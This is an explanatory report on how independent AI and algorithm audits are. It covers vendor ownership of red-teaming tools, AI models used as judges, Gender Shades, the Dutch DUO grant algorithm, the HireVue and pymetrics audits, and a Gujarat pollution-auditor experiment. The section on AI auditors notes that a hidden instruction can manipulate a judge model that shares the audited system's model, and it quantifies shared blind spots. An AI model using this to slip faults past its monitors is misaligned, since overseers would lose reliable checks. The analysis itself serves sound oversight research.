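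OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises the clearest question about independence, because a frontier developer now owns a tool that its customers use to test models. OpenAI (2026) said it would build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, along with reports to help customers meet compliance requirements. A company could then get its agent, the agent's tests and the test records from one supplier. When the agent runs on an OpenAI model, the test is no longer independent of the developer, even if the customer carries it out.

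In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep the tool open source and to keep supporting other providers' models. They say more than 350,000 developers have used it. Because the code is public, outsiders can inspect the tests or maintain their own version. But OpenAI will have the most influence over which new attacks the official version includes, and the announcement gives users no way to enforce the founders' promises.

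CrowdStrike, a security company, plans to sell Dreadnode's tests and Fiddler's monitoring, and has announced a switch for stopping AI agents. It has little reason to hide faults in another company's model and some reason to exaggerate them, because it sells protection against them. It is not independent when it uses these products on its own AI.

Haize Labs, by contrast, has largely left the market, and frontier developers have lost an outside tester that used to red-team their systems. Dina (2026) reported in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* that the Haize Labs team will become the research group of Beacon, a holding company with 45 software businesses.

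Not every testing firm has been sold. Dina (2026) reported in *Schwartz* that Alice, which red-teams models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, had raised $140 million from investors. No developer owns Alice, but it still works for the developers whose models it tests. None of these cases shows that a change of owner has altered a test result, and most of the deals are recent.

### When AI systems do the auditing

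Many testing products use one AI model as a judge to score another's outputs, which is much cheaper than paying people to do so. Companies also use AI agents to check every transaction where human auditors would check a sample. The judge may run on the same model as the system it examines, in which case a hidden instruction that manipulates one is likely to manipulate the other. A model also tends to give higher scores to text like its own.

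*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) estimates the effect with a model that engineers use for backup systems that fail together. If an agent checks 1,000 faulty invoices and misses 10% of them, 100 get through. A second reviewer that also misses 10%, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, would miss about 10 of those 100, so about 1% of the faulty invoices would get past both.

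Now suppose that the second reviewer runs on the same model and that 90% of each one's misses have a common cause. About 90 of the 100 missed invoices then lie in a blind spot that both share. For *k* reviewers on one model, counting the original agent,

$$P(\text{fault escapes}) = \gamma + (1-\gamma)q^k$$

Here γ is the chance that a fault lies in the shared blind spot, 0.09 in this example, and *q* is the chance that a reviewer misses any other fault, about 0.011. The share of faults that escape is 9.01% with two reviewers and 9.00% with ten, because extra copies only help with faults outside the blind spot.

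Using several brands of model helps less than one might expect. In an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones. If ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors, the effective number of judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges are worth about two independent ones when the correlation between judges, ρ, is about 0.44. If ρ were 0.5, no number of judges would be worth more than two independent ones.

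Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the 90% share of common misses and did not measure it. The correlation between judges also can't show that they share a blind spot, since they may fail together because some faults are hard for everybody. In the nine-judge experiment, the blind-spot model predicts that all nine judges would miss 4.64% of faults, while an alternative based on difficulty predicts 0.94%. Both models fit the data for pairs of judges, so researchers would have to test groups of three or more to tell them apart.

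The paper grades an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system, and how easily someone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. In one comparison, an outside firm that uses the client's own AI model finds and reports, in the worst case, only 8.9% of the faults the client missed. An in-house team with different technology and better-protected records finds and reports 51.6%, or 30.6% under a more cautious assumption. These figures also rest on assumed values, but they illustrate how an outside auditor can lose much of the benefit of its independence by using the client's technology.

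Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend using fixed-rule programs for any check that allows them, such as matching an invoice with an order, and having a named human sign the final opinion. A fixed-rule program has no learned blind spots, but it checks only what its programmers thought to include. If it reads the client's records, it also inherits any errors in them.

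## Face analysis and Dutch student grants, two audits followed by changes

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial online services that guess a person's sex from a photograph of the face, offered by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). They had the same black-box access as any software developer using the services, so they needed no help from the companies. The audit was third-party, although Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time. Microsoft's program made the fewest mistakes, but the method was public, so others could repeat the test.

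### A test with 1,270 politicians

Existing collections of test photographs could hardly have revealed the problem. One US government set of 500 people included only about 22 darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, chosen for their contrast in skin colour and their high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist graded each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. The researchers called the first three types lighter and the other three darker. About 270 of the politicians were darker-skinned women.

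On average the programs looked respectable, with between 87.9% and 93.7% of faces labelled correctly. The averages hid large differences between groups:

| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

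Each figure is the share of the group that the program assigned to the wrong sex. (The paper defines its error rate through "positive predictive value", which is a different measure, but its numbers add up only on this reading.)

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether the gap arose because African parliaments had published worse photographs. They looked separately at the 437 South African politicians, who included people of both skin groups and whose portraits were sharp and consistently lit. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no mistakes with anyone else, so picture quality couldn't fully explain the gap. The researchers did not conclude that dark skin alone caused the errors, because dark skin might go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

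### Named and unnamed companies

In December 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies a version of the paper without company names, to give them time to respond. *The New York Times* reported the results, with names, in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its program 66 days after the December notice, and Microsoft and Megvii followed after a little over six months. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on all three in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and the small face-recognition firm Kairos.

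| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Microsoft's program had mislabelled about 56 of the darker-skinned women in 2017, and a year later it mislabelled about four.

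This is among the best evidence that publicity about an audit has changed AI products. Raji and Buolamwini tested the products directly instead of relying on the companies' promises. The largest improvements were for the group the audit had singled out, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit hadn't named, help to rule out industry-wide progress as the explanation, because their error rates were still in the range where the named companies had started.

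But five companies is a small sample, and nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Those two may have improved just as fast as the other three, from a worse start. The companies to be named were also not chosen at random, whereas researchers in Gujarat randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit. Kairos's poor result suggests that knowing about the problem was not enough to fix it, though a small company may also have needed more time.

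The companies also knew what kind of test to expect, and a company that prepares for a known test may improve less on other photographs. The researchers had not released their photo collection, but the portraits were on parliamentary websites and the paper explained how to reassemble the set. IBM built its own version and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only the faces on which its program was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%.

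It may not improve at all on other tasks. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory, examined 189 face-recognition algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. As a remedy, IBM built a more diverse training set from photographs on the website Flickr, but it did so without the consent of the people in them.

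### Amazon's objections and sales to police

Amazon disputed its result in January 2019. It argued that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them, that the researchers had tested an outdated version of its software, Rekognition, and that police should accept only matches with at least 99% confidence. Buolamwini replied that customers may keep using old versions, and that bias in one of a company's face-analysis products is a reason to doubt its others.

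Amazon was right that face analysis and face matching are different tasks, so its 31.4% error rate is not an estimate of how often police would identify the wrong person. NIST later found that racial gaps were common in face matching too, but Amazon had not submitted an algorithm to that study. The argument about confidence is weaker. In the first audit, IBM's program gave very high confidence scores for lighter-skinned faces and much lower ones for darker-skinned women. A high threshold therefore removes many of the difficult faces from the count, which lowers the published error rate even if the program has not improved.

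In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year and later extended this indefinitely, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until the United States had a federal law governing it. Gender Shades had helped build opposition to face recognition. Amazon shareholders cited it when they asked the company to stop selling its software to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. San Francisco and other cities had already restricted the technology.

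But the three companies acted during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, more than two years after the audit. By then Microsoft had almost eliminated the error Buolamwini and Gebru had measured, so that error can't have been its main reason for withdrawing. There is much stronger evidence that the audit led to better products than that it led to the withdrawals.

### How DUO selected students

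Buolamwini and Gebru chose their own targets and published what they found. The Dutch government, by contrast, paid for the audits of a student-grant algorithm, but only after journalists had exposed it.

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023 the student-finance agency, DUO, looked for students who falsely claimed to have left home. Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), a letter from the education ministry to parliament, describes the four steps:

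1. A program gave every student with the larger grant risk points for age, type of education and distance from the parents' home.
2. DUO staff went through the resulting list and decided whom to visit.
3. A contractor visited the student's address or questioned the neighbours.
4. DUO read the contractor's report and decided whether to reclaim money. It could add a fine.

Scores ran from 0 to 180, and DUO treated 60 or more as high risk. Students scored higher if they were young, attended vocational education or lived near their parents. In the second step, staff also followed written instructions, which ruled out visits to student houses, for example, but treated an address where nobody was supposed to live as a reason to visit. The education minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the program followed fixed rules, did not learn from data and used no artificial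 intelligence. An auditor can still compare its results between groups, as with a trained model.

### Journalists first, then auditors

In June 2023 NOS op 3, part of the Dutch public broadcaster, and the investigative newsroom Investico reported that DUO's checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background. The minister later recalled in the Tweede Kamer that the government had immediately told DUO to stop using the risk model. DUO dropped the model and switched to random checks before any of the auditors had reported.

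The ministry then hired the accounting firm PwC. According to Rijksoverheid's *Update controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2023), the investigation was to examine every step in the process and whether it could lead to direct or indirect discrimination. DUO separately hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. PwC and Algorithm Audit were both second-party auditors. The Dutch data protection authority opened its own inquiry.

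PwC found that DUO had not directly used data on students' origins to select them for checks, as the minister, Dijkgraaf (2024), confirmed to parliament. PwC had no data on individual students' backgrounds, so it compared neighbourhoods instead. It considered it plausible that DUO had checked applicants from areas with many residents of migrant background more often than their risk profile would predict. The minister concluded from this in March 2024 that DUO had discriminated indirectly, meaning that apparently neutral rules had put some groups at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. He apologised on behalf of the government.

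Statistics Netherlands then supplied data on students' origins, which let Algorithm Audit measure the disparity more directly. The program had rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. DUO staff had picked them for home visits six times as often. If both ratios refer to all students with the larger grant, the staff's choices roughly tripled the program's disparity. The auditors found no sign that individual officials had discriminated on purpose. The instructions may have contributed to the disparity, for instance because skipping student houses shifted the checks to students who lived elsewhere.

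An analysis of random samples of students that DUO had checked in 2014 and 2017 showed that age and level of education predicted too little fraud to be useful. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and for students in higher education. DUO might still have justified its criteria if they had predicted fraud well, but it had held data showing otherwise for years. The trade publication Computable reported that the data protection authority also found indirect discrimination and concluded that DUO had never evaluated how the algorithm worked. PwC found that both DUO and the ministry had failed to act on earlier warnings.

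### Finding the bias without data on origin

Privacy law often keeps auditors from seeing data on ethnicity. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an auditor could have noticed the problem without such data. The researchers included staff of Algorithm Audit, so they already knew about the problem. The researchers' software repeatedly splits students into clusters by education, age and distance from their parents to find those the algorithm treats differently. They set aside a fifth of the records to test whether the differences could be due to chance.

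The software sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters. The algorithm had rated 50% of students in the first cluster as high risk, compared with 19% in the second and 3% in the third. The researchers then used grouped figures from Statistics Netherlands to estimate that 41%, 17% and 10% of students in these clusters, respectively, had a non-European migration background.

The method still needed data on origin to show bias by origin. The software sorted students by the same three characteristics that the algorithm had used to score them, so it was bound to find clusters with different scores. Only with the figures from Statistics Netherlands could anyone show that these clusters also differed by origin. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts and say that it can't establish unlawful discrimination by itself. They measured who received a high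 score rather than who had broken the rules, because DUO had reviewed only 3,179 students closely enough to know.

### Repayment and compensation

On 29 October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that DUO could not use evidence from a home visit against a student, because DUO had selected the student through a discriminatory process. DUO had no other evidence, so the court overturned its decision. About 80 similar cases were pending, and the government expected to lose them. Two weeks later it announced that it would cancel every fine and repayment demand resulting from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. This affected about 10,000 students and would cost just over €47 million, plus €14 million for administration.

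Most of the students had never appealed or had appealed and lost, so their cases were closed. Dutch law lets people ask for a closed case to be reopened if new facts emerge, and the ministry accepted that the findings of PwC and Algorithm Audit, together with the apology that followed, counted as new facts. It decided to reverse the decisions in the closed cases without waiting for requests, partly because that would be cheaper.

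In April 2026 the government also accepted liability for damages, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), another letter to parliament. It is offering €2,000 plus interest to each of the roughly 10,000 students DUO penalised, who can ask for an individual assessment instead. It will offer €500 each to about 12,000 others who had a home visit but no penalty. Up to 4,000 students from trials of the system between 2009 and 2012 can also apply. The government expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, bringing the total to roughly €141 million.

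DUO began the repayments in September 2025 and expects to finish them in 2028, but the last damages claims may take until 2030. Some of the money will go to students who did live with their parents, because the government can no longer use the evidence against them. DUO is handling the compensation itself, and some students doubt that it can be objective. The government has set aside €4 million for independent legal help.

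In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism cited the DUO case and advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling to deliver public services, the university magazine Advalvas reported.

### How often audits have consequences

Outcomes like these are unusual. In their review of AI audits, Birhane and colleagues call concrete results such as product recalls, policy changes or bans "fairly uncommon". Most of the academic audits they collected, from conferences between 2018 and 2022, only measured a problem. Among studies of particular products, models or algorithms, 32.5% of the abstracts mentioned bias, but only 14% mentioned accountability. The auditors seldom demanded a specific change, and the effects of their work were often unclear. The review names Gender Shades as one of the exceptions.

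Journalists had the most impact of all the groups in the review. Investigations by the American newsrooms ProPublica and The Markup led to changes at large technology companies and helped end an algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants. Campaigning lawyers also had notable successes. Foxglove, a British non-profit, helped to overturn an algorithm that had set school-leavers' exam grades and to stop another that sorted visa applications. The results of audits by consultancies were mostly unclear. Critics found that the audit HireVue commissioned of its hiring tools was too general to support any specific demand.

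The review doesn't give a percentage of audits that had consequences, and its method could not have produced a reliable one. Birhane and colleagues searched widely for academic audits but picked prominent organisations to represent journalism and campaigning, which makes audits by those groups look more effective by comparison. Successful audits also leave more of a public record, and law firms and consultancies keep much of their work confidential. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives a more optimistic account of the same review, describing audits outside universities as often leading to sanctions. Its example is the British data regulator's £12.7 million fine on TikTok for misusing children's data. Unlike most auditors, however, a regulator can impose fines itself.

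Birhane and colleagues conclude that effective audits tend to name a particular target, ask for specific changes and communicate their results outside the research community. It also helps if auditors work with the people affected, or if someone with legal powers takes up the findings. They consider the type of auditor and the timing less important. The Dutch case supports this view, because PwC and Algorithm Audit were both paid contractors who reported after the algorithm had stopped, and their findings still helped thousands of students get their money back.

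No court backed Gender Shades. The pressure on companies probably came mainly from competition, because the audit named several at once and each had reason to worry that the others would fix their products first. Raji and Buolamwini recommend naming several companies over keeping vendors anonymous or testing only one. Birhane and colleagues add that a very specific audit can make it harder to argue for broader change. Microsoft corrected almost all the errors on the politicians' faces, but this did not settle whether police should use face recognition at all.

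## HireVue and pymetrics, which paid for their own audits

Most companies that pay for an AI audit do not publish the report. Two American hiring-software companies, HireVue and pymetrics, each commissioned an audit in 2020 and released the favourable result. Critics accused HireVue of audit washing. One of these critics thought much better of the pymetrics audit, although pymetrics had also paid its auditors.

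### What ORCAA examined at HireVue

HireVue's software scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and short games. By 2019, critics were attacking the company for including applicants' facial movements in the score. EPIC, an American privacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the fairness expert on HireVue's advisory board, resigned because the company was reluctant to drop video analysis. That December, HireVue told Fortune (2019) that it was choosing an outside auditor.

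HireVue chose ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's firm, which did the audit in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit*, an eight-page report dated December 2020, covers only one use of the software, ready-made tests for people early in their careers. The software scored these applicants on eight qualities, such as adaptability, and ranked them. Employers interviewed those at the top, rejected those at the bottom and had a person review the rest. ORCAA did not examine the custom tests that HireVue builds to predict, say, an applicant's future sales. It warned that the audited use was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business.

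ORCAA describes the audit as an extended conversation. It asked HireVue staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neurodivergent applicants how the software could fail. It then agreed with HireVue on which concerns were most serious, and reviewed the company's documents on how it tested its models. ORCAA did not look at the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). Its conclusion that HireVue complied with the four-fifths rule therefore rests largely on HireVue's account of its own tests.

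ORCAA also concluded that the software accurately predicted the scores trained human reviewers would have given. But if those reviewers were biased, accurate software would copy their bias. The comparison also doesn't show who would do the job well. HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) reported that HireVue hired another firm, Landers Workforce Science, to examine that question.

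### What HireVue announced

HireVue (2021) published the result on 12 January. ORCAA had written that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", meaning the ones it had audited. HireVue's press release replaced "the assessments" with "[HireVue] assessments", which made a finding about one product look as if it covered all of the company's assessments. The next sentence did identify the early-career test, but called it "representative".

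Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on one use, and that the two companies had picked one that shared much with the tests most applicants take. Alex Engler (2021) wrote in Fast Company that ORCAA had proposed a broader examination. ORCAA wrote in its report only that it had encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case, which does not settle which account is right. O'Neil declined to comment.

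Anyone could download the report after accepting a legal agreement. Engler had to promise not to share it, so he could not quote the passages he thought HireVue had misrepresented.

In the same press release, HireVue said that it had stopped building facial analysis into new tests. It said that it had acted "independently", and ORCAA confirms that the phase-out began before the audit. In *Industry leadership*, Zuloaga (2021) explained that language-analysis software had improved so much that video added little. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, also mentioned bad press in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Older tests kept facial analysis until their next annual review, so the software was still analysing some applicants' faces at the time of the announcement.

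### What Northeastern tested at pymetrics

Pymetrics sold a set of twelve online games. An employer's best staff played them, and a model then identified applicants who played similarly. The company promised never to release a model that failed the four-fifths rule, and it hired Christo Wilson's team at Northeastern University to check.

Under the contract, which Northeastern University has published, pymetrics paid the university $104,465 in three instalments, none of which depended on the result. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues write in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that pymetrics had paid in full before they delivered their findings. Pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft for trade secrets, start fixing any faults and have its fixes recorded. It could not edit the findings or stop their publication. Wilson also agreed not to work for a competitor for six months.

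The contract applied the four-fifths rule by sex and by race, and the researchers worked from five questions:

| Question | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Reading the source code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | Checking the code and training data | No |
| Can a client sneak a biased model past the checks? | Feeding in skewed or invented data on employees | The researchers could not do it |
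| Can pymetrics' own staff release a biased model? | Reviewing procedures | The software would allow it, but staff must complete a checklist of over 100 questions and a colleague reviews each model |
| Does the handling of missing data distort the result? | Comparing seven ways of filling the gaps | Not enough to change whether the model passed |

The researchers had the source code and eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. One notebook was a blank template and the other seven came from real clients, including one that came with the client's full data. Pymetrics itself drew five of the seven at random, and the researchers assumed that it had acted in good faith. They also watched one of its data scientists build a model, to confirm that the company used the code they had read.

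Wilson and colleagues kept their methods secret from pymetrics, though they write that the company knew they might use synthetic data. But the contract described the synthetic-data test more precisely, giving the example of training data made up entirely of white men, so at least one of the attacks can't have surprised pymetrics much.

The least favourable findings for pymetrics concerned missing data. Black players tended to have more gaps in their results, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median for all players, the least accurate of the seven methods. Its model still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile. But the fairest model the researchers found was a new one, trained after they filled the gaps with a more accurate method. It recognised only 68% of the employer's best staff, compared with 75% for the original.

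These figures come from the team's own report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues. The conference paper, whose authors include four pymetrics employees, omits the figures. It says the researchers found no alternative that outperformed the original "in terms of fairness or predictive performance". That is hard to reconcile with the fuller report unless a model had to be better on both counts. According to the paper, pymetrics did not write or alter the results. Readers can compare the two versions only because the university had insisted on the right to publish.

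### What the pymetrics audit left out

The researchers agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or to test combined groups such as Black women. That second exclusion could hide a large disparity. Suppose that equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply, and the model passes 60% of each group except Black women, of whom it passes 40%. Women as a whole then pass at a rate of 50%, and so do Black applicants as a whole:

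$$\frac{\text{women}}{\text{men}} = \frac{\text{Black}}{\text{white}} = \frac{0.50}{0.60} \approx 0.83 \qquad \frac{\text{Black women}}{\text{any other group}} = \frac{0.40}{0.60} \approx 0.67$$

The model passes the test by sex and by race separately, but the ratio for Black women is well below the 0.80 threshold. Pymetrics had been interested in testing combined groups but worried that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard the law didn't require could lead to a legal dispute.

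Wilson's team also did not examine whether the games predict how well people do their jobs. That is a serious gap for an employer, since choosing applicants at random would also satisfy the four-fifths rule. The researchers, who are computer scientists, said the question was beyond their expertise.

### The two audits compared

| | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One use of ready-made tests | The standard process for building game-based models |
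| Evidence | Interviews and company documents | Source code, data from one client, staff procedures |
| Publication | Full report, behind a legal agreement | Report with one section removed, plus contract and budget |
| What the auditor took on trust | HireVue's test results and its progress on fixes | That the code and data were the real ones |

A favourable finding about pymetrics gives an employer considerable evidence about how the software behaves, because outsiders tried to disprove a specific claim by the company and failed. A favourable finding about HireVue is also worth knowing, but it gives less of this evidence, because it means that a consultancy discussed the risks with the people affected and found the company's account satisfactory.

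Through interviews, ORCAA heard about problems it would probably have missed by only reading the code, such as applicants who give up halfway through a test or don't understand what it measures. The Northeastern team did not set out to interview applicants.

In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Engler points out that the more thorough auditors had university salaries, while ORCAA depends on clients. Their sources of income may explain the difference in thoroughness, but so may their methods. Zuloaga told HR Brew that HireVue had given ORCAA everything it asked for. Two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations, although an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat comes much closer to doing so. Ryan Carrier, who runs the auditor-training organisation ForHumanity, rejected both audits as "a consulting gig" because neither followed an independent standard.

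### The case against commissioned audits

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu presented the fullest version of the audit-washing charge in a 2022 report for the German Marshall Fund, a think-tank. According to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices*, their central claim is that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst distracts from harm or even excuses it.

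Without agreed criteria for what an audit must test, a company can call almost any check an audit. Humanly, another hiring company, used the word when an outside firm checked its chatbot's vocabulary for biased language. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, admitted to VentureBeat that an algorithm audit was whatever the chosen auditor offered.

Without fixed criteria, the client has a large say in an audit's scope and can steer the auditor away from its most doubtful products. ORCAA did not examine HireVue's custom tests, which Engler thought were among the most likely to be biased. The pymetrics audit used the company's preferred definition of fairness, though American regulators also used that definition.

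The company then decides what the public hears. HireVue released the whole report, but far more people read a press release than download eight pages under a legal agreement. An auditor who objects to the publicity may not say so publicly, because of a confidentiality agreement or fear of losing the next client. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the audit firm Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down companies that insisted on reviewing her audits before release.

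Finally, the good news reassures customers and regulators, who then don't ask questions they otherwise would have. This step would make a weak audit worse than none, but it has the least evidence. HireVue's announcement drew critical articles in Fast Company, VentureBeat and MIT Technology Review. Employers may still have been reassured, but nobody seems to have measured this.

The charge fits HireVue's press release better than it fits ORCAA's report, which states its limits plainly. But ORCAA went beyond its evidence in places. It wrote that HireVue "ensures that every assessment complies" with the main legal standard, and it praised the company for acting on the findings while admitting it had not verified the fixes. The charge is weakest against pymetrics, because the researchers described at length what the audit left out and anyone can read the contract.

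### The reply from auditors and their clients

Companies that commission audits, and the auditors they hire, answer that only an invited auditor can see inside a private system. An outsider who played pymetrics' games could not have learned that a careless employee was able to upload an untested model. Wilson and colleagues call their arrangement a cooperative audit, in which the company opens its code without fear that a competitor will copy it. They also defend accepting payment, arguing that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them and universities would rely on graduate students' free labour.

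Punishing companies for imperfect openness also carries a risk. If a partial disclosure brings a company worse publicity than silence, its lawyers will advise it to disclose nothing. Amazon scrapped its own CV-screening tool after finding that it was biased against women, but said nothing until Reuters uncovered the story. Engler, though a critic of HireVue, concedes that its audit was slightly more transparent than purely private checks would have been.

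This argument is strongest where the law gives outsiders no access, though it is a weaker case for leaving them without it. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Outsider Oversight* that policy on algorithms has neglected a lesson from other fields, which is to enable third parties to take part effectively.

### Did the audits lead to fixes?

The second part of the reply is that a company may quietly fix what a private audit finds. ORCAA's report lists 20 measures at HireVue. It labels six as finished or under way before the audit, four as completed afterwards, and ten as still in progress or only planned.

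One of the four shows how a fix can fall short. HireVue's software sent about 5% of videos to a human reviewer because they contained too little to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority applicants more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that the software's training data contained enough short answers, then let the software score them. This closed the gap in human review rates, but ORCAA doesn't report whether the affected applicants scored better or worse as a result.

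HireVue is the only source for all of this. Raji and Buolamwini repeated a test of face analysis, but nobody did the same for HireVue. The company's best-known change, ending facial analysis, came more from public criticism and the company's own research than from the audit. The researchers who audited pymetrics suggested that a different way of filling in missing data might work slightly better, but they don't report in either of their publications that the company adopted it.

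When New York City later required bias audits of hiring tools, HireVue and Harver, which had bought pymetrics, took on the audits for their customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*.

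## Factories in Gujarat and who pays the auditor

HireVue and pymetrics both paid their auditors, so comparing them can't show what the auditors would have found if somebody else had paid. To learn that, researchers would need many similar audits and would have to choose at random which auditors depended on the client. No such experiment seems to exist for AI, but Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues ran one with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports that auditors gave far fewer false readings once the factories no longer chose or paid them, and that the dirtiest factories then polluted less.

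### How the ordinary audits worked

In 1995 farmers took Gujarat's government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The state's High Court responded by requiring yearly audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant in the later experiment chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Duflo and colleagues call these firms third-party auditors, but they were second-party auditors in the stricter sense because the factories hired them.

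The rules were tough on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. It could also close a plant that filed no report and cut off its water and electricity.

But judging by their prices, auditors often skipped the measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Both auditors and factories said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely reviewed them.

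### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly moved 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
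3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers compared the two readings for each pollutant:

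$$\Delta = \frac{\text{auditor's reading} - \text{college's reading}}{\text{standard deviation of the colleges' readings}}$$

They then averaged these differences across pollutants, so an auditor could offset a reading that was too low for one pollutant with one that was too high for another.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers favoured plants whose auditors also worked under the new system. That made the two groups easier to compare, but the results may not represent every audit under the old system.

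### What the repeat measurements showed

The legal limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% had readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found that 59% of plants were over the limit.

Across all the pollutants, the paper's estimates imply these shares of readings within the limit:

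| | According to the auditors | According to the colleges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false "compliant" readings. About three plants in ten filed no audit report in a given year, and those plants may have differed from the rest. When the researchers reweighted the data to allow for this, the estimated reduction was 19 percentage points instead of 23.

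In 2010, 15 of the 34 active audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the new system, so the improvement can't have come only from the more honest firms signing up. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14% there.

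About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives this as a 28% cut. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The share of readings within the limit rose by 2.7 percentage points, which was also small enough to be chance.

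The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Capping a few extreme readings taken under the old system shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

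### Why auditors and factories changed

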